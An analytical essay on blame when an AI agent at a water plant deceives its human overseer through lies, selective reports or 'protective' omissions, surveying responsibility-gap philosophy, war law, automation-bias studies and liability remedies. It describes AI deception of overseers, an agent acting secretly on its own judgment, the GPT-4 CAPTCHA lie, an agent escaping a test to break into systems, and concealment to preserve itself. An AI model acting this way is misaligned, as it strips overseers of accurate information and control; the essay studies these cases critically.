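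Alessandra already knew where her dog was and nothing prevented her from remembering, whereas the officer never knew the fact that the agent was keeping from her. Philosophers who hold this view usually require that the person faced no significant obstacle to using her abilities, and deliberate concealment surely is one.

Other critics base blame on how much concern for others a person's act shows. On most versions of this view, to be blamed, the person must still know what she is doing and what will probably follow. An officer who cares about the town and approves because a test came back clean shows no lack of concern, but one who avoids the sensor log because she would rather not find a problem does show it.

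Rosen's principle that blame for the act depends on blame for the ignorance is plausible for missing facts like the failed test. But he also requires a knowing fault, which is too strict for someone whose job is to check. The officer accepted a duty to look after the water, and her employer and the town rely on her to do it even when she doesn't feel like it. If she skips a required check out of laziness, she can't excuse herself by saying she never thought about whether skipping it was wrong. FitzPatrick's standard fits her position best because, under it, her blame depends on what she could reasonably have done to find out.

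### The officer's blame in each variant

By that standard, the officer is not to blame in most of the variants unless we add something to the story.

| Variant | Why she didn't know | What would make her blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The agent reported the bad result as good | Skipping a required comparison with the sensor's own record |
| Selective report | The agent left out the bad result | Knowing that two tests were due and not asking about the second |
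| Protective omission | The agent left it out to prevent a needless stop | The same as for the selective report |
| Honest gap | A connection failed | Ignoring a warning that the connection was down |
| Agreed filter | She had told the agent to leave out such readings | Setting the rule carelessly, or keeping it after signs that it was unsafe |

The agent's motive makes no difference to how much the officer can be blamed. She sees the same screen in the selective report and the protective omission, and has the same chance of discovering the bad reading. In the protective omission, the agent hides the reading because she has a habit of panicking. That habit may be a failing in an overseer, but it doesn't put her partly at fault, because she had no reason to expect that the agent would respond to it by deceiving her.

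Deception by itself doesn't change whether the overseer is to blame. If she was equally careful, she has just as good an excuse when a cable breaks as when the agent conceals the reading. Deception matters to blame mainly because it can remove the signs that would have alerted a careful person. A broken cable may leave a blank space on the screen, while an agent seeking approval may fill that space with something reassuring.

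In the case of the agreed filter, the officer's ignorance comes from her own earlier choice, but that alone doesn't make her blameworthy. If she studied the false alarms, got her managers' agreement and reviewed the rule every month, she took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. But she is to blame for what she missed if she set the rule because the alarms interrupted her reading, even though she didn't know about the bad test that night.

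### The duty to check

An overseer's duty to inform herself begins before the night of the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a duty that van den Hoven developed in earlier work, using the example of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, which steers two planes apart when they come dangerously close. The pilot leaves this to the system by default in a split-second emergency, but he can override it, for example when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system.

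A pilot who discovers in mid-air that he can't override the system has no time to do anything about it. Van den Hoven therefore thinks the pilot must check before entering the cockpit that his working environment will let him do his duty, or have someone else check for him. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for the collision even though he was helpless when it happened. Van den Hoven calls this duty to make sure that one can carry out one's other duties a "meta-task responsibility".

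The pilot cannot inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed to do their part, that person may be responsible for the crash instead of the pilot.

At the plant, the officer should find out before her shift whether the stop button works and whether she will be able to tell if the water is unsafe. She can easily test the button, but it is much harder to check whether the agent reports everything, since the agent may influence the result.

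Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of every 100 agents of this type report selectively. The officer asks her agent whether it shows her every reading. All 90 honest agents would say yes, and so would 9 of the 10 selective ones. If her agent says yes, the chance that it is selective is still about 9% (9/99), barely below the initial 10%. Now suppose she instead compares the agent's reports with samples it doesn't know about, a check that exposes 8 of the 10 selective agents. If her agent passes, the chance that it is selective falls to about 2% (2/92).

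An officer who only asks the question has in a sense checked the system, but she has learned almost nothing. Whether she can be blamed for this depends on whether she could have known how weak the check was. She had a reasonable basis for trusting the agent's self-test if the provider told her it was reliable, but not if her training had warned her never to rely on the agent's description of itself.

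When an agent can mislead the person checking it, her main duty is to find out whether she has any source of information that the agent cannot affect. She can do this without understanding how the agent works, by asking where the readings come from, who else receives them and whether she can see them without going through the agent. If everything goes through the agent, she should tell her managers that she cannot do the job they have given her. She might even refuse to approve changes of this kind until they give her another source.

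That last step may be too much to expect of an employee who could lose her job for refusing. A pilot can usually decline to fly an unsafe aircraft because his profession and the law protect him, but a night-shift officer may not have that protection. If she has reported the problem and her managers have told her to carry on, she should not bear most of the blame for a later deception.

### Mistakes in war

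Military law has long had to judge people who acted on bad information. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if she acted with intent and knowledge. A mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it "negates the mental element required by the crime" (Article 32). A commander who sincerely believes that a building is an arms depot does not intend to attack civilians, so the mistake can be a complete defence.

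Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, describe a case in which an AI system flags a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat signatures and activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes, but it was a shelter for displaced families. The case raises the question of whether programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors are criminally responsible when an AI leads humans into such a mistake.

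The article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable. Read literally, it would protect a commander who sincerely held a foolish belief. The words "should have known" appear in Article 28 of the Statute, but that article concerns commanders who fail to prevent crimes by forces under their control. The rule for civilian superiors is more lenient and requires that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Neither rule was written for a person misled by a machine about her own decision. Piątkowski observes that the final draft of the Statute left out liability for "wilful blindness", based on what a person should have known.

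The Rendulic rule sets a stricter standard, forbidding courts to judge battlefield decisions with hindsight. It is named after Lothar Rendulic, who commanded a German army retreating through northern Norway in 1944. His troops destroyed homes across two counties and forced the inhabitants to leave, supposedly to delay a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of these charges. The judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him at the time and held that his judgment might have been faulty but was not criminal.

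Nobuo Hayashi explains the modern version in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). A commander's error must be honest and objectively reasonable, given the information available at the time. Attackers have a duty to verify their targets, so an attacker who errs because he didn't check available information acts unreasonably. Hayashi thinks the International Criminal Court should read the same requirement into Article 32, partly to stop people from using wilful blindness as a defence.

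The case also shows how courts can misapply the rule. Historians who have re-examined the case doubt that Rendulic thought the destruction was necessary. The plan seems to have come from Josef Terboven, who ran the German occupation of Norway and had political reasons for removing the population. The judges largely accepted Rendulic's account of what he had feared. An overseer who says an AI misled her might also be inventing an excuse, but investigators could test her claim against a reliable record of what was on her screen.

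American policy allows commanders to rely on others for their facts. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the Pentagon's law-of-war manual as saying that people may rely on information obtained from "other persons or means". The commentary interprets international law as requiring a decision-maker to consider all relevant and reasonably available information. The U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the same revision says that commanders may act quickly on a good-faith assessment, but also describes a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

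An inquiry that applied the Rendulic rule to the plant would judge the officer on the readings she saw and those she could reasonably have obtained. The bad reading was not reasonably available to her if the agent had the only copy, but it probably was if the sensor's own memory held a copy that she could have opened in a minute. The inquiry would also have to ask how much time the agent gave her. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes commanders who must answer for target recommendations from AI systems that they did not build and cannot fully audit. They have ninety seconds to decide, so a check that takes ten minutes is not much use to them.

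Some writers see no special problem if nobody is guilty after such a mistake. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to one of them, Kevin Jon Heller, who compares accidents involving autonomous weapons with a human soldier's honest mistake, which the law does not treat as a crime. Heller thinks accountability gaps for machines matter only if they are larger than those for human soldiers.

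This argument is fair for accidents but less convincing when a system selects what the human sees. An army can compare a soldier's honest mistakes with those of other soldiers and improve its training. If a system causes many mistakes by presenting weak evidence as strong, each commander may have a good excuse, and the next may be misled in the same way. It may be right to excuse each of them, but someone still needs to find out why they are all making the same mistake.

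### The nearest human

In practice, people often blame the operator before they know what she could see. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

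One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

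Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the control room's design and management's attitudes, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole cause when the operators had wrong information and managers had left a recurring filter problem unsolved for weeks.

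Three Mile Island resembles the honest gap, since nobody arranged for the instruments to mislead the operators. The officer may be even easier to blame in the case of the selective report, because if the log doesn't record what the agent left out, she appears to have approved a dangerous change under no pressure.

Calling a failure "human error" can end an inquiry too early, as a more recent case shows. In 2026 an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an internal investigation reported by the *New York Times* found that outdated data had led to the school being misidentified as a military base. The investigators denied that the technology had caused this and called it a common human error. The article argues that AI targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions, so one can't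 simply separate the human's error from the system.

Rules that require human oversight may make this worse. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein reports the criticism that such rules improperly make humans responsible without giving them real control over the automation, and that studies consistently find no improvement in the systems' performance. He also criticises much of this research for relying on artificial experiments and treating all oversight as the same. He classifies overseers as final decision-makers, system operators or merely inputs to a supply chain, and accountability works differently for each. The officer looks like a final decision-maker, although the agent largely determined what she would decide.

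The EU AI Act does not say that the overseer must bear the blame. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains that the provider has the main responsibility for working out oversight measures. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The charge that overseers are made to take the blame therefore applies less to the text of the law than to what may happen after an accident, when the overseer's name is in the log and the provider's decisions are spread over years of design documents.

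### How well people notice

Whether the officer could have noticed that something was wrong is partly an empirical question. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes automation bias, in which people follow a machine despite other available information, from complacency, in which trust in the machine makes them less vigilant.

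Automation bias can be large even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

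All of these radiologists could see the image and could have disagreed with the suggestion. The officer sees only the data the agent selected. So she would probably do worse than they did, although reading a mammogram is harder than noticing that a test has failed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a military setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators, but the result suggests that short training courses might give overseers just enough knowledge to trust a system too much.

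Explanations can mislead people further. For *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI Systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 23,840 observations from 1,192 people who judged news headlines with an AI's help. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong label without an explanation did. A tendency to think carefully did not reliably protect people. People found explanations less credible when the reasoning was logically invalid, but this would not help the officer with the selective report, because its reasoning is valid for the facts it includes.

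*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The study did not test approval decisions, and an overseer might be more suspicious than a potential donor, who has no duty to look for hidden faults in the request. Still, the result suggests that an overseer can't count on resisting an AI just because she would resist a skilled human.

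People sometimes resist deception. In a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, an agent tried to deceive a real software maintainer, who refused. We can't infer from one refusal how often overseers would notice a deception, but it is a reason not to assume they never can.

Other experiments study the people who assign blame afterwards. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presented participants with hypothetical crashes in which a car under the shared control of two drivers killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But when a human and a machine both made errors, they blamed the machine less. If the same pattern holds for oversight, observers who count the officer's approval as an error may blame the agent, and perhaps the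 people behind it, less than they should.

### What she should have known

These experiments weaken the claim that the officer should have seen through the report. If most trained officers would have approved on the same evidence, it is hard to say that she fell below a reasonable standard by approving.

But people can still be to blame for a common failure. If every officer at the plant ignores the sensor log, each may still be negligent. An experiment can measure how often people miss something, but not how hard they should have looked. That depends on the danger, the burden of checking and whether a useful check was available. If the officer could have opened an independent record in one minute and thousands of people were going to drink the water, she should have opened it, even if 90% of her colleagues wouldn't have.

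Anyone who works with AI agents can read about systems that mislead people, but an officer can't tell from this general warning which reports may be misleading. She can't reject every request without making the agent useless, and the warning makes no difference if she accepts them all. Still, it may be unreasonable for her to trust a single clean reading. The warning gives her a reason to ask for an independent source, and gives the company a stronger reason to provide one.

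Her excuse also weakens with time. Suppose the technician finds the hidden reading at midnight and tells her about it, and the agent asks for another approval the following evening, again with one good result. If she approves without looking at the sensor's own data, she can no longer say she had no reason to suspect anything. If the company still hasn't given her access to that data, she should refuse. If her managers then order her to approve the request anyway, they will struggle to claim that the decision was hers.

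## Who else answers: developers, deployers, institutions or nobody

When a deceived person has a good excuse, it is natural to blame whoever deceived her. English criminal law does this through the doctrine of innocent agency, which treats someone who tricks another person into carrying out a crime as its author and the person tricked as his instrument.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) retells an old case in which a man named Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. In a later case, a husband persuaded a drunken friend to have sex with his wife by leading him to believe that she consented. The court held the husband guilty although he hadn't performed the act himself.

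Like the friend in the second case, the officer at the water plant acted on a belief that someone else had planted. Suppose a human engineer had hidden the bad reading from her, knowing that the water was dangerous. If people had died, a court could have treated him as though he had switched off the filter himself.

### When the deceiver is not a person

The doctrine requires a deceiver who can be guilty. Krook points out that an AI agent has no legal personality, no legal capacity to act and no guilty mind. When the agent deceives the officer, the doctrine can still excuse her, but it cannot hold the agent guilty in her place.

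In 2023, a judge sentenced a man who had told a chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot had replied, "That's very wise," and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. Krook thinks a human who had said the same would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the judge reached no conclusion about whether the chatbot was guilty.

The doctrine still works if the designers built the agent to hide bad readings. The agent is then like the apple, a tool the designers use to deceive the officer, and a court would not have to ask whether software has a mind. The difficulty arises when the agent learned in training to hide readings and no human wanted it to.

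Krook focuses mainly on people whom AI agents hire through online job platforms. One such platform, RentAHuman, already lets agents advertise physical tasks. In one of his examples, a user gets round an agent's safeguards and has it plan a terrorist attack. The agent pays different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space and get tickets to a sporting event. Each task is legal, and none of the workers sees the plan. The user is clearly guilty. But in another example, the user only says "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user intended no crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may not have known what they were helping to run.

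Krook considers the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker in five such scenarios. Of the 20 results, he finds the party clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, while the other ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence. This count overstates the problem, because five of the nine are for the AI agent itself and a scenario needs only one liable person to avoid a gap. But all four parties can escape liability at once, as in the pyramid scheme.

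### Matthias and Sparrow on why nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator this control by telling her what the machine will do. She is responsible if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
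3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. The operator cannot make up for this by supervising the machine if it works too fast for her or has information that she lacks.
5. In such cases nobody has enough control to be responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias thinks that we cannot do without such machines, so we must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

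The fourth premise fits the officer's case well. Matthias mentions machines such as car navigation computers, which are designed to have more information than the driver. The plant's agent also has more information than the officer, but partly because it left something out.

The third premise is weaker because it treats prediction as all or nothing. The manufacturer can't predict which passenger the lift will strand, but it can predict that the lift will sometimes strand someone, and it can fit an override. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. Yet a bottling company that knows one bottle in 10,000 will explode is responsible for the injuries, even though it can't tell which one will. Matthias concedes in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising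 their dangers. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agent drops bad readings, but doesn't warn the plant, is responsible too.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) draws a stronger conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. His main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He rules out three candidates for that responsibility.

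The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less the programmers can predict or control it, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer also accepts a risk when he sends the weapon out, as he does when he orders artillery fire. But artillery doesn't choose its own targets, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold him responsible. The machine cannot be responsible because punishment requires suffering, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering. If nobody can fairly be held responsible, using the weapon is wrong.

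Sparrow also anticipated the officer's problem. He says that requiring human approval would avoid the difficulty for a while, but that a version of it returns if the human relies on information from an AI. For example, a fighter pilot's computer might label other aircraft as friends or enemies. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if those labels are wrong, or even "deliberately" misleading.

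His list of candidates seems too short, since it leaves out the officials who bought the weapon and the government that decided how much testing it needed. The comparison with parents is also doubtful because developers, unlike parents, can run many simulated battles before releasing a weapon and recall every unit if one behaves badly.

### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias and Sparrow are mostly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think the difficulty of assigning blame is only one of four problems.

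A culpability gap arises when someone's conduct causes harm that they could have avoided, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The selective report creates this gap only if the developer and the water company have excuses as good as the officer's. If someone at either company knew that the agent tended to report selectively and kept quiet, that person is culpable and there is no gap.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. A doctor who relied on an opaque AI for a diagnosis may be unable to do this. The officer can say that the test was clean, but she doesn't know that the agent selected the test she saw, so her explanation leaves out the main cause of her decision. This may be worse than having no explanation, because people who hear a clear and sincere answer tend to stop asking. The selective report creates this gap in accountability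 once it misleads her, whoever is to blame.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. If the town owns the plant, the mayor might tell the council that a trained officer reviewed the change and approved it. This would be true, but it would leave the council as badly informed as the officer was. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that gaps in public accountability also arise when public bodies buy systems from private companies that refuse to disclose how they work. The council may likewise be told that the agent's training is a trade secret.

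Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap appears when people don't realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. Deception makes this gap more likely by hiding the signs that would prompt them to act. Nothing may go wrong on most nights when the agent hides a reading, and a manager who sees fewer shutdowns will conclude that the agent is doing well. He may even renew the developer's contract.

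An inquiry could therefore find someone to blame and still leave the other gaps open. If it dismisses one engineer but the agent's reports still omit information, the officer on the next shift will be no better able to explain her decisions.

### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the debate should focus on "control gaps" instead. A machine has a control gap when its causal control over events falls short of the guidance control it should have, which requires responding properly to reasons. They suggest four ways to close such gaps: making artificial agents into moral agents, providing meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control.

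The plant's agent has this kind of gap, since it controls what the officer learns but lacks a decent colleague's concern for her reasons. Turning it into a moral agent may never be possible, and human control has just failed. Safety engineering is more promising because it can work whatever the officer believes. Engineers could connect the sensors directly to a relay that keeps the filter stage running whenever any reading is bad, even if she approves skipping it. The plant would lose some flexibility, because the relay would also respond to faulty sensors. Social control could include surprise inspections, or contracts that make the developer pay for each concealed reading.

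This approach helps in deciding how to run the plant from now on, but not in deciding who answers for the water people have already drunk. A company that closes a control gap can still owe an explanation for having left it open.

The word "gap" also covers more than one problem. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". At the plant, we should at least distinguish cases where nobody is responsible from cases where nobody can find out who is. If the agent's log leaves out the hidden reading, investigators may be unable to identify a culpable engineer and wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

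### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers deny that these machines create responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding people responsible are richer and more flexible than the case for such gaps assumes. We can ask someone to explain herself, apologise or change how she works without first proving that she had full control. Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and thinks they can be responsible because they are in command. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that the problem reduces to the older problems of many hands and collective agency.

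These arguments work well against the water company. Its director let one agent collect, select and present the evidence. He could have chosen otherwise, so he controlled whether an agent could deceive an officer, though not what it left out that evening. The arguments are less convincing against the officer, who was in command but had no reason to give a different order.

Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that machines do nothing until a human activates them, so we should not treat what they do as actions of their own. In his thought experiment, a car factory runs by itself once someone presses a button. If it builds the cars as designed, the person who pressed the button is responsible for them. In a second version, the robots discover that a part is missing and redesign the car instead of stopping. Calderonio concedes that holding the person fully responsible for this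 result "may be too much", but he argues that the robots did not decide anything, because they were carrying out a program that allowed them to adapt.

This is a good reason not to treat the agent as the culprit. In the plant case, the more relevant start button is the one the water company pressed months earlier, when it put the agent into service. The people who made that decision had time to investigate, and the agent wasn't yet choosing what they saw at the plant. The argument seems to point to the officer, since she pressed the last button before the filter stage went off, but she did so because the agent had selected evidence that would lead her to press it.

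### Whether a gap would be bad

Other sceptics accept that there may be gaps but doubt that they matter. Peter Königs asks his opponents to say more clearly when gaps occur, and tries to answer the worry that they would have bad consequences. John Danaher thinks a gap can even be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs someone, and he thinks leaving them to a machine can relieve people of a moral burden.

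According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI systems with bridges, which sometimes collapse although nobody is culpable. Society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions, the risk to each person is small, and failures are as rare as technology allows.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right that we shouldn't insist on finding a culprit for every accident. Engineers can count how often bridges fail and compare the result with the agreed limit, because a bridge can't influence its own inspection report. But an agent that hides bad readings also hides evidence of how often it does this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that somebody has to set the limit, and that engineers may choose one the rest of society wouldn't accept.

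Danaher's argument depends on the machine taking the burden away. The officer still carries it, because the log records her approval of the change and she has to live with a choice the agent largely made for her.

A responsibility gap may also make it harder for victims to understand what happened to them. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), people make sense of harm partly by adjusting their resentment as they learn the motives of those who caused it. AI agents can disrupt this process, which further harms victims whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Someone who fell ill from the water may first resent the officer, then learn that an AI deceived her and not know what to feel towards it.

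### Whether the developer could have foreseen it

The argument for a culpability gap works only if the developer could not have foreseen how its agent would behave. A developer who could have foreseen that the agent would deceive people cannot excuse itself by saying that learning machines are unpredictable.

By 2023, testers had seen an AI deceive a human into helping it. Calderonio describes how the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model wrote to a worker on the job site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had suggested using the site and prompted the model to reason about its answer, but they did not tell it to lie.

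OpenAI described the test in its technical report on GPT-4. Krook notes that internal tests and audits can be evidence of what a developer knew. A company that has published such a result can hardly claim that deception by its next model was unimaginable.

The developer could still say that nobody predicted this omission on this evening. That is probably true, but the test for foreseeability in negligence law is whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen harm of this general kind. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes a similar point about an incident in July 2026, when an agent escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed each of its roughly 17,600 actions, but people had told it to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and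 relied on containment that failed.

The developer has a better defence if it tested thoroughly for concealment and found none, perhaps because the agent behaved differently during tests. That excuses the developer for not knowing about the concealment, but not for selling the agent as a plant's only source of readings. If tests can miss concealment, the developer should say so and specify which independent instruments the buyer needs. Sparrow is right that a clear warning can shift responsibility to the user, but a line in the manual such as "outputs may be incomplete" is not enough, because the plant's operators can't work out from it what to do.

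The developer might also say that it followed normal practice in its industry. Under an English rule that Krook discusses, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts what she did, as long as the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. Once the leading developers test for deception, a developer that doesn't will find this defence harder to use. Even if no developer checks whether agents withhold facts from their overseers, a court could decide that the industry's practice is illogical.

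Some scholars define negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a hidden reading will cause £10 million of harm at a plant. The expected harm is £200,000 a year. If a second data line from the sensors costs £30,000 a year and removes the risk, a plant without one is negligent by this definition.

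Now suppose that no plant has a second line, and that the developer could halve the risk with a testing programme costing £5 million a year. The programme would save £100,000 a year at each plant, so no single plant could justify it. But if the developer supplied 200 plants, it would save £20 million a year. The plant is therefore mainly responsible for installing independent instruments, and the developer for searching for hidden habits.

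The developer might argue that the officer's approval broke the causal chain between its product and the harm. Krook considers a similar defence for cases where a user bypasses a model's safeguards. English courts generally require a free, deliberate and informed act to break the chain. That user knows what he is doing, but the officer's approval was not informed. Innocent agency can't make the AI guilty, but the idea behind it is still useful here, because people cannot escape responsibility by blaming someone their own product deceived.

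### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals place the burden on different people, and none of them closes all four gaps.

| Remedy | Who bears the burden | Gap it helps to close | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Developer or deployer | Active responsibility, by making harm expensive | Blame and explanation |
| Accepting responsibility voluntarily | A senior person | Moral accountability | Blame for what that person could not control |
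| State liability | The state, and so taxpayers | Public accountability, in part | Individual blame |
| Duties to keep records | Developer and deployer | Moral and public accountability | Compensation |
| Legal personhood for AI | The AI's assets, and so whoever funds them | None fully, but victims get a defendant | Blame, explanation and much of the compensation |

Strict liability makes a company answer for harm even if it took reasonable care. Krook proposes it for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole, and compares them to chemical manufacturers. For users, he borrows from the English law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper who knows his animal is dangerous is liable for what it does. At the plant, strict liability would mean that the residents would not have to prove what anyone foresaw. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that rich companies can easily afford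 to pay, and that liability applies to risky behaviour only once it causes provable harm.

Deception also makes harm harder to prove. Suppose residents could prove concealment in only a quarter of the cases where the agent hid a reading. With the figures used above, the company would expect to pay £50,000 a year instead of £200,000. A safeguard that removed the risk for £100,000 a year would then benefit the town but lose the company money. Courts could correct this by presuming concealment whenever the company can't show which readings the agent had and which it displayed. The expected payment would return to £200,000, and the safeguard would be worth buying for the company.

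This is one reason to combine liability with a duty to keep records. DeBardeleben argues that an organisation's liability must become controls and evidence before the agent acts, because otherwise it matters only after the damage. He also recommends that the process proposing an action not be its only approver and auditor. The plant's record should therefore come from the sensors and the screen, not from the agent.

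A person can also choose to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that someone of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" by accepting responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does. The director of the water company could do the same for the agent. Residents would know whom to question, and he would have a strong reason to inspect the agent's reports. But his promise can't make him culpable for an omission he had no way of discovering, and it means little if he can later shift the blame to the officer.

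The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should be liable when an autonomous weapon's actions seriously violate the laws of war, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. She calls such violations "war torts". If the town owned the plant, a similar rule would require it to compensate the people who fell ill, even if they could not identify a guilty engineer. But they would pay part of this compensation themselves through their taxes, unless the town could recover the money from the developer.

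The most radical proposal is to make the AI itself a legal person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can assign separately, without deciding whether an AI is conscious. It points to maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. Similarly, a court could seize the operating funds of an AI that keeps running after its owner is gone.

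This makes sense for an agent that nobody owns, but the plant's agent has a developer and a deployer, and personhood would give both of them someone else to blame. If the agent had £100,000 and caused £10 million of harm, the victims would recover 1% of their losses. Krook objects that after the system was punished, a user could open a new account and run it again. DeBardeleben raises an objection that bears more directly on oversight, warning that an AI with a strong interest in preserving itself might conceal defects to keep its authority. Threatening the agent with penalties could therefore make its reports more selective.

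### Who answers in each variant

Assume the bad reading was accurate, people fell ill, and the officer had made every check her job required. In all five variants, the water company should compensate those who fell ill and explain what happened, because it chose how to run the plant. It can then claim money from the developer if the agent was at fault. The officer should say what she saw and did, even if she deserves no blame.

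| Variant | Who is most likely to be to blame | When nobody is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Developer | Careful tests could not have revealed the habit, and the company had no reason to suspect it |
| Selective report | Developer and water company | Both took reasonable precautions |
| Protective omission | Developer, or managers who knew | As for the selective report |
| Honest gap | Whoever maintained the connection | It failed despite proper maintenance |
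| Agreed filter | Officer and managers who set the rule | The rule was a reasonable risk |

In the case of the lie, the developer should answer first. There is little excuse for not giving the agent a bad reading and checking whether it reports the reading as good, because the test is so obvious. If an employee made the agent lie, the doctrine of innocent agency applies and what followed counts as his own act.

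The selective report is harder to catch because every statement in it is true. The developer is to blame if it rewarded the agent for approvals without checking what the agent's reports left out. The company shares the blame if it gave the officer no other source of readings, and more so if it chose this agent because it caused few shutdowns. If both took reasonable precautions, there is a culpability gap, but the residents are still owed money and an explanation.

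In the protective omission case, the developer is responsible for letting the agent act secretly on its own estimate. The agent's good aim may make this more forgivable, but the officer never agreed to let it decide. Managers who knowingly allowed the practice are also to blame, because they had in effect given the agent the officer's job. If the sensor had turned out to be faulty, nobody would have had to answer for bad water, but the developer would still have owed the plant an explanation.

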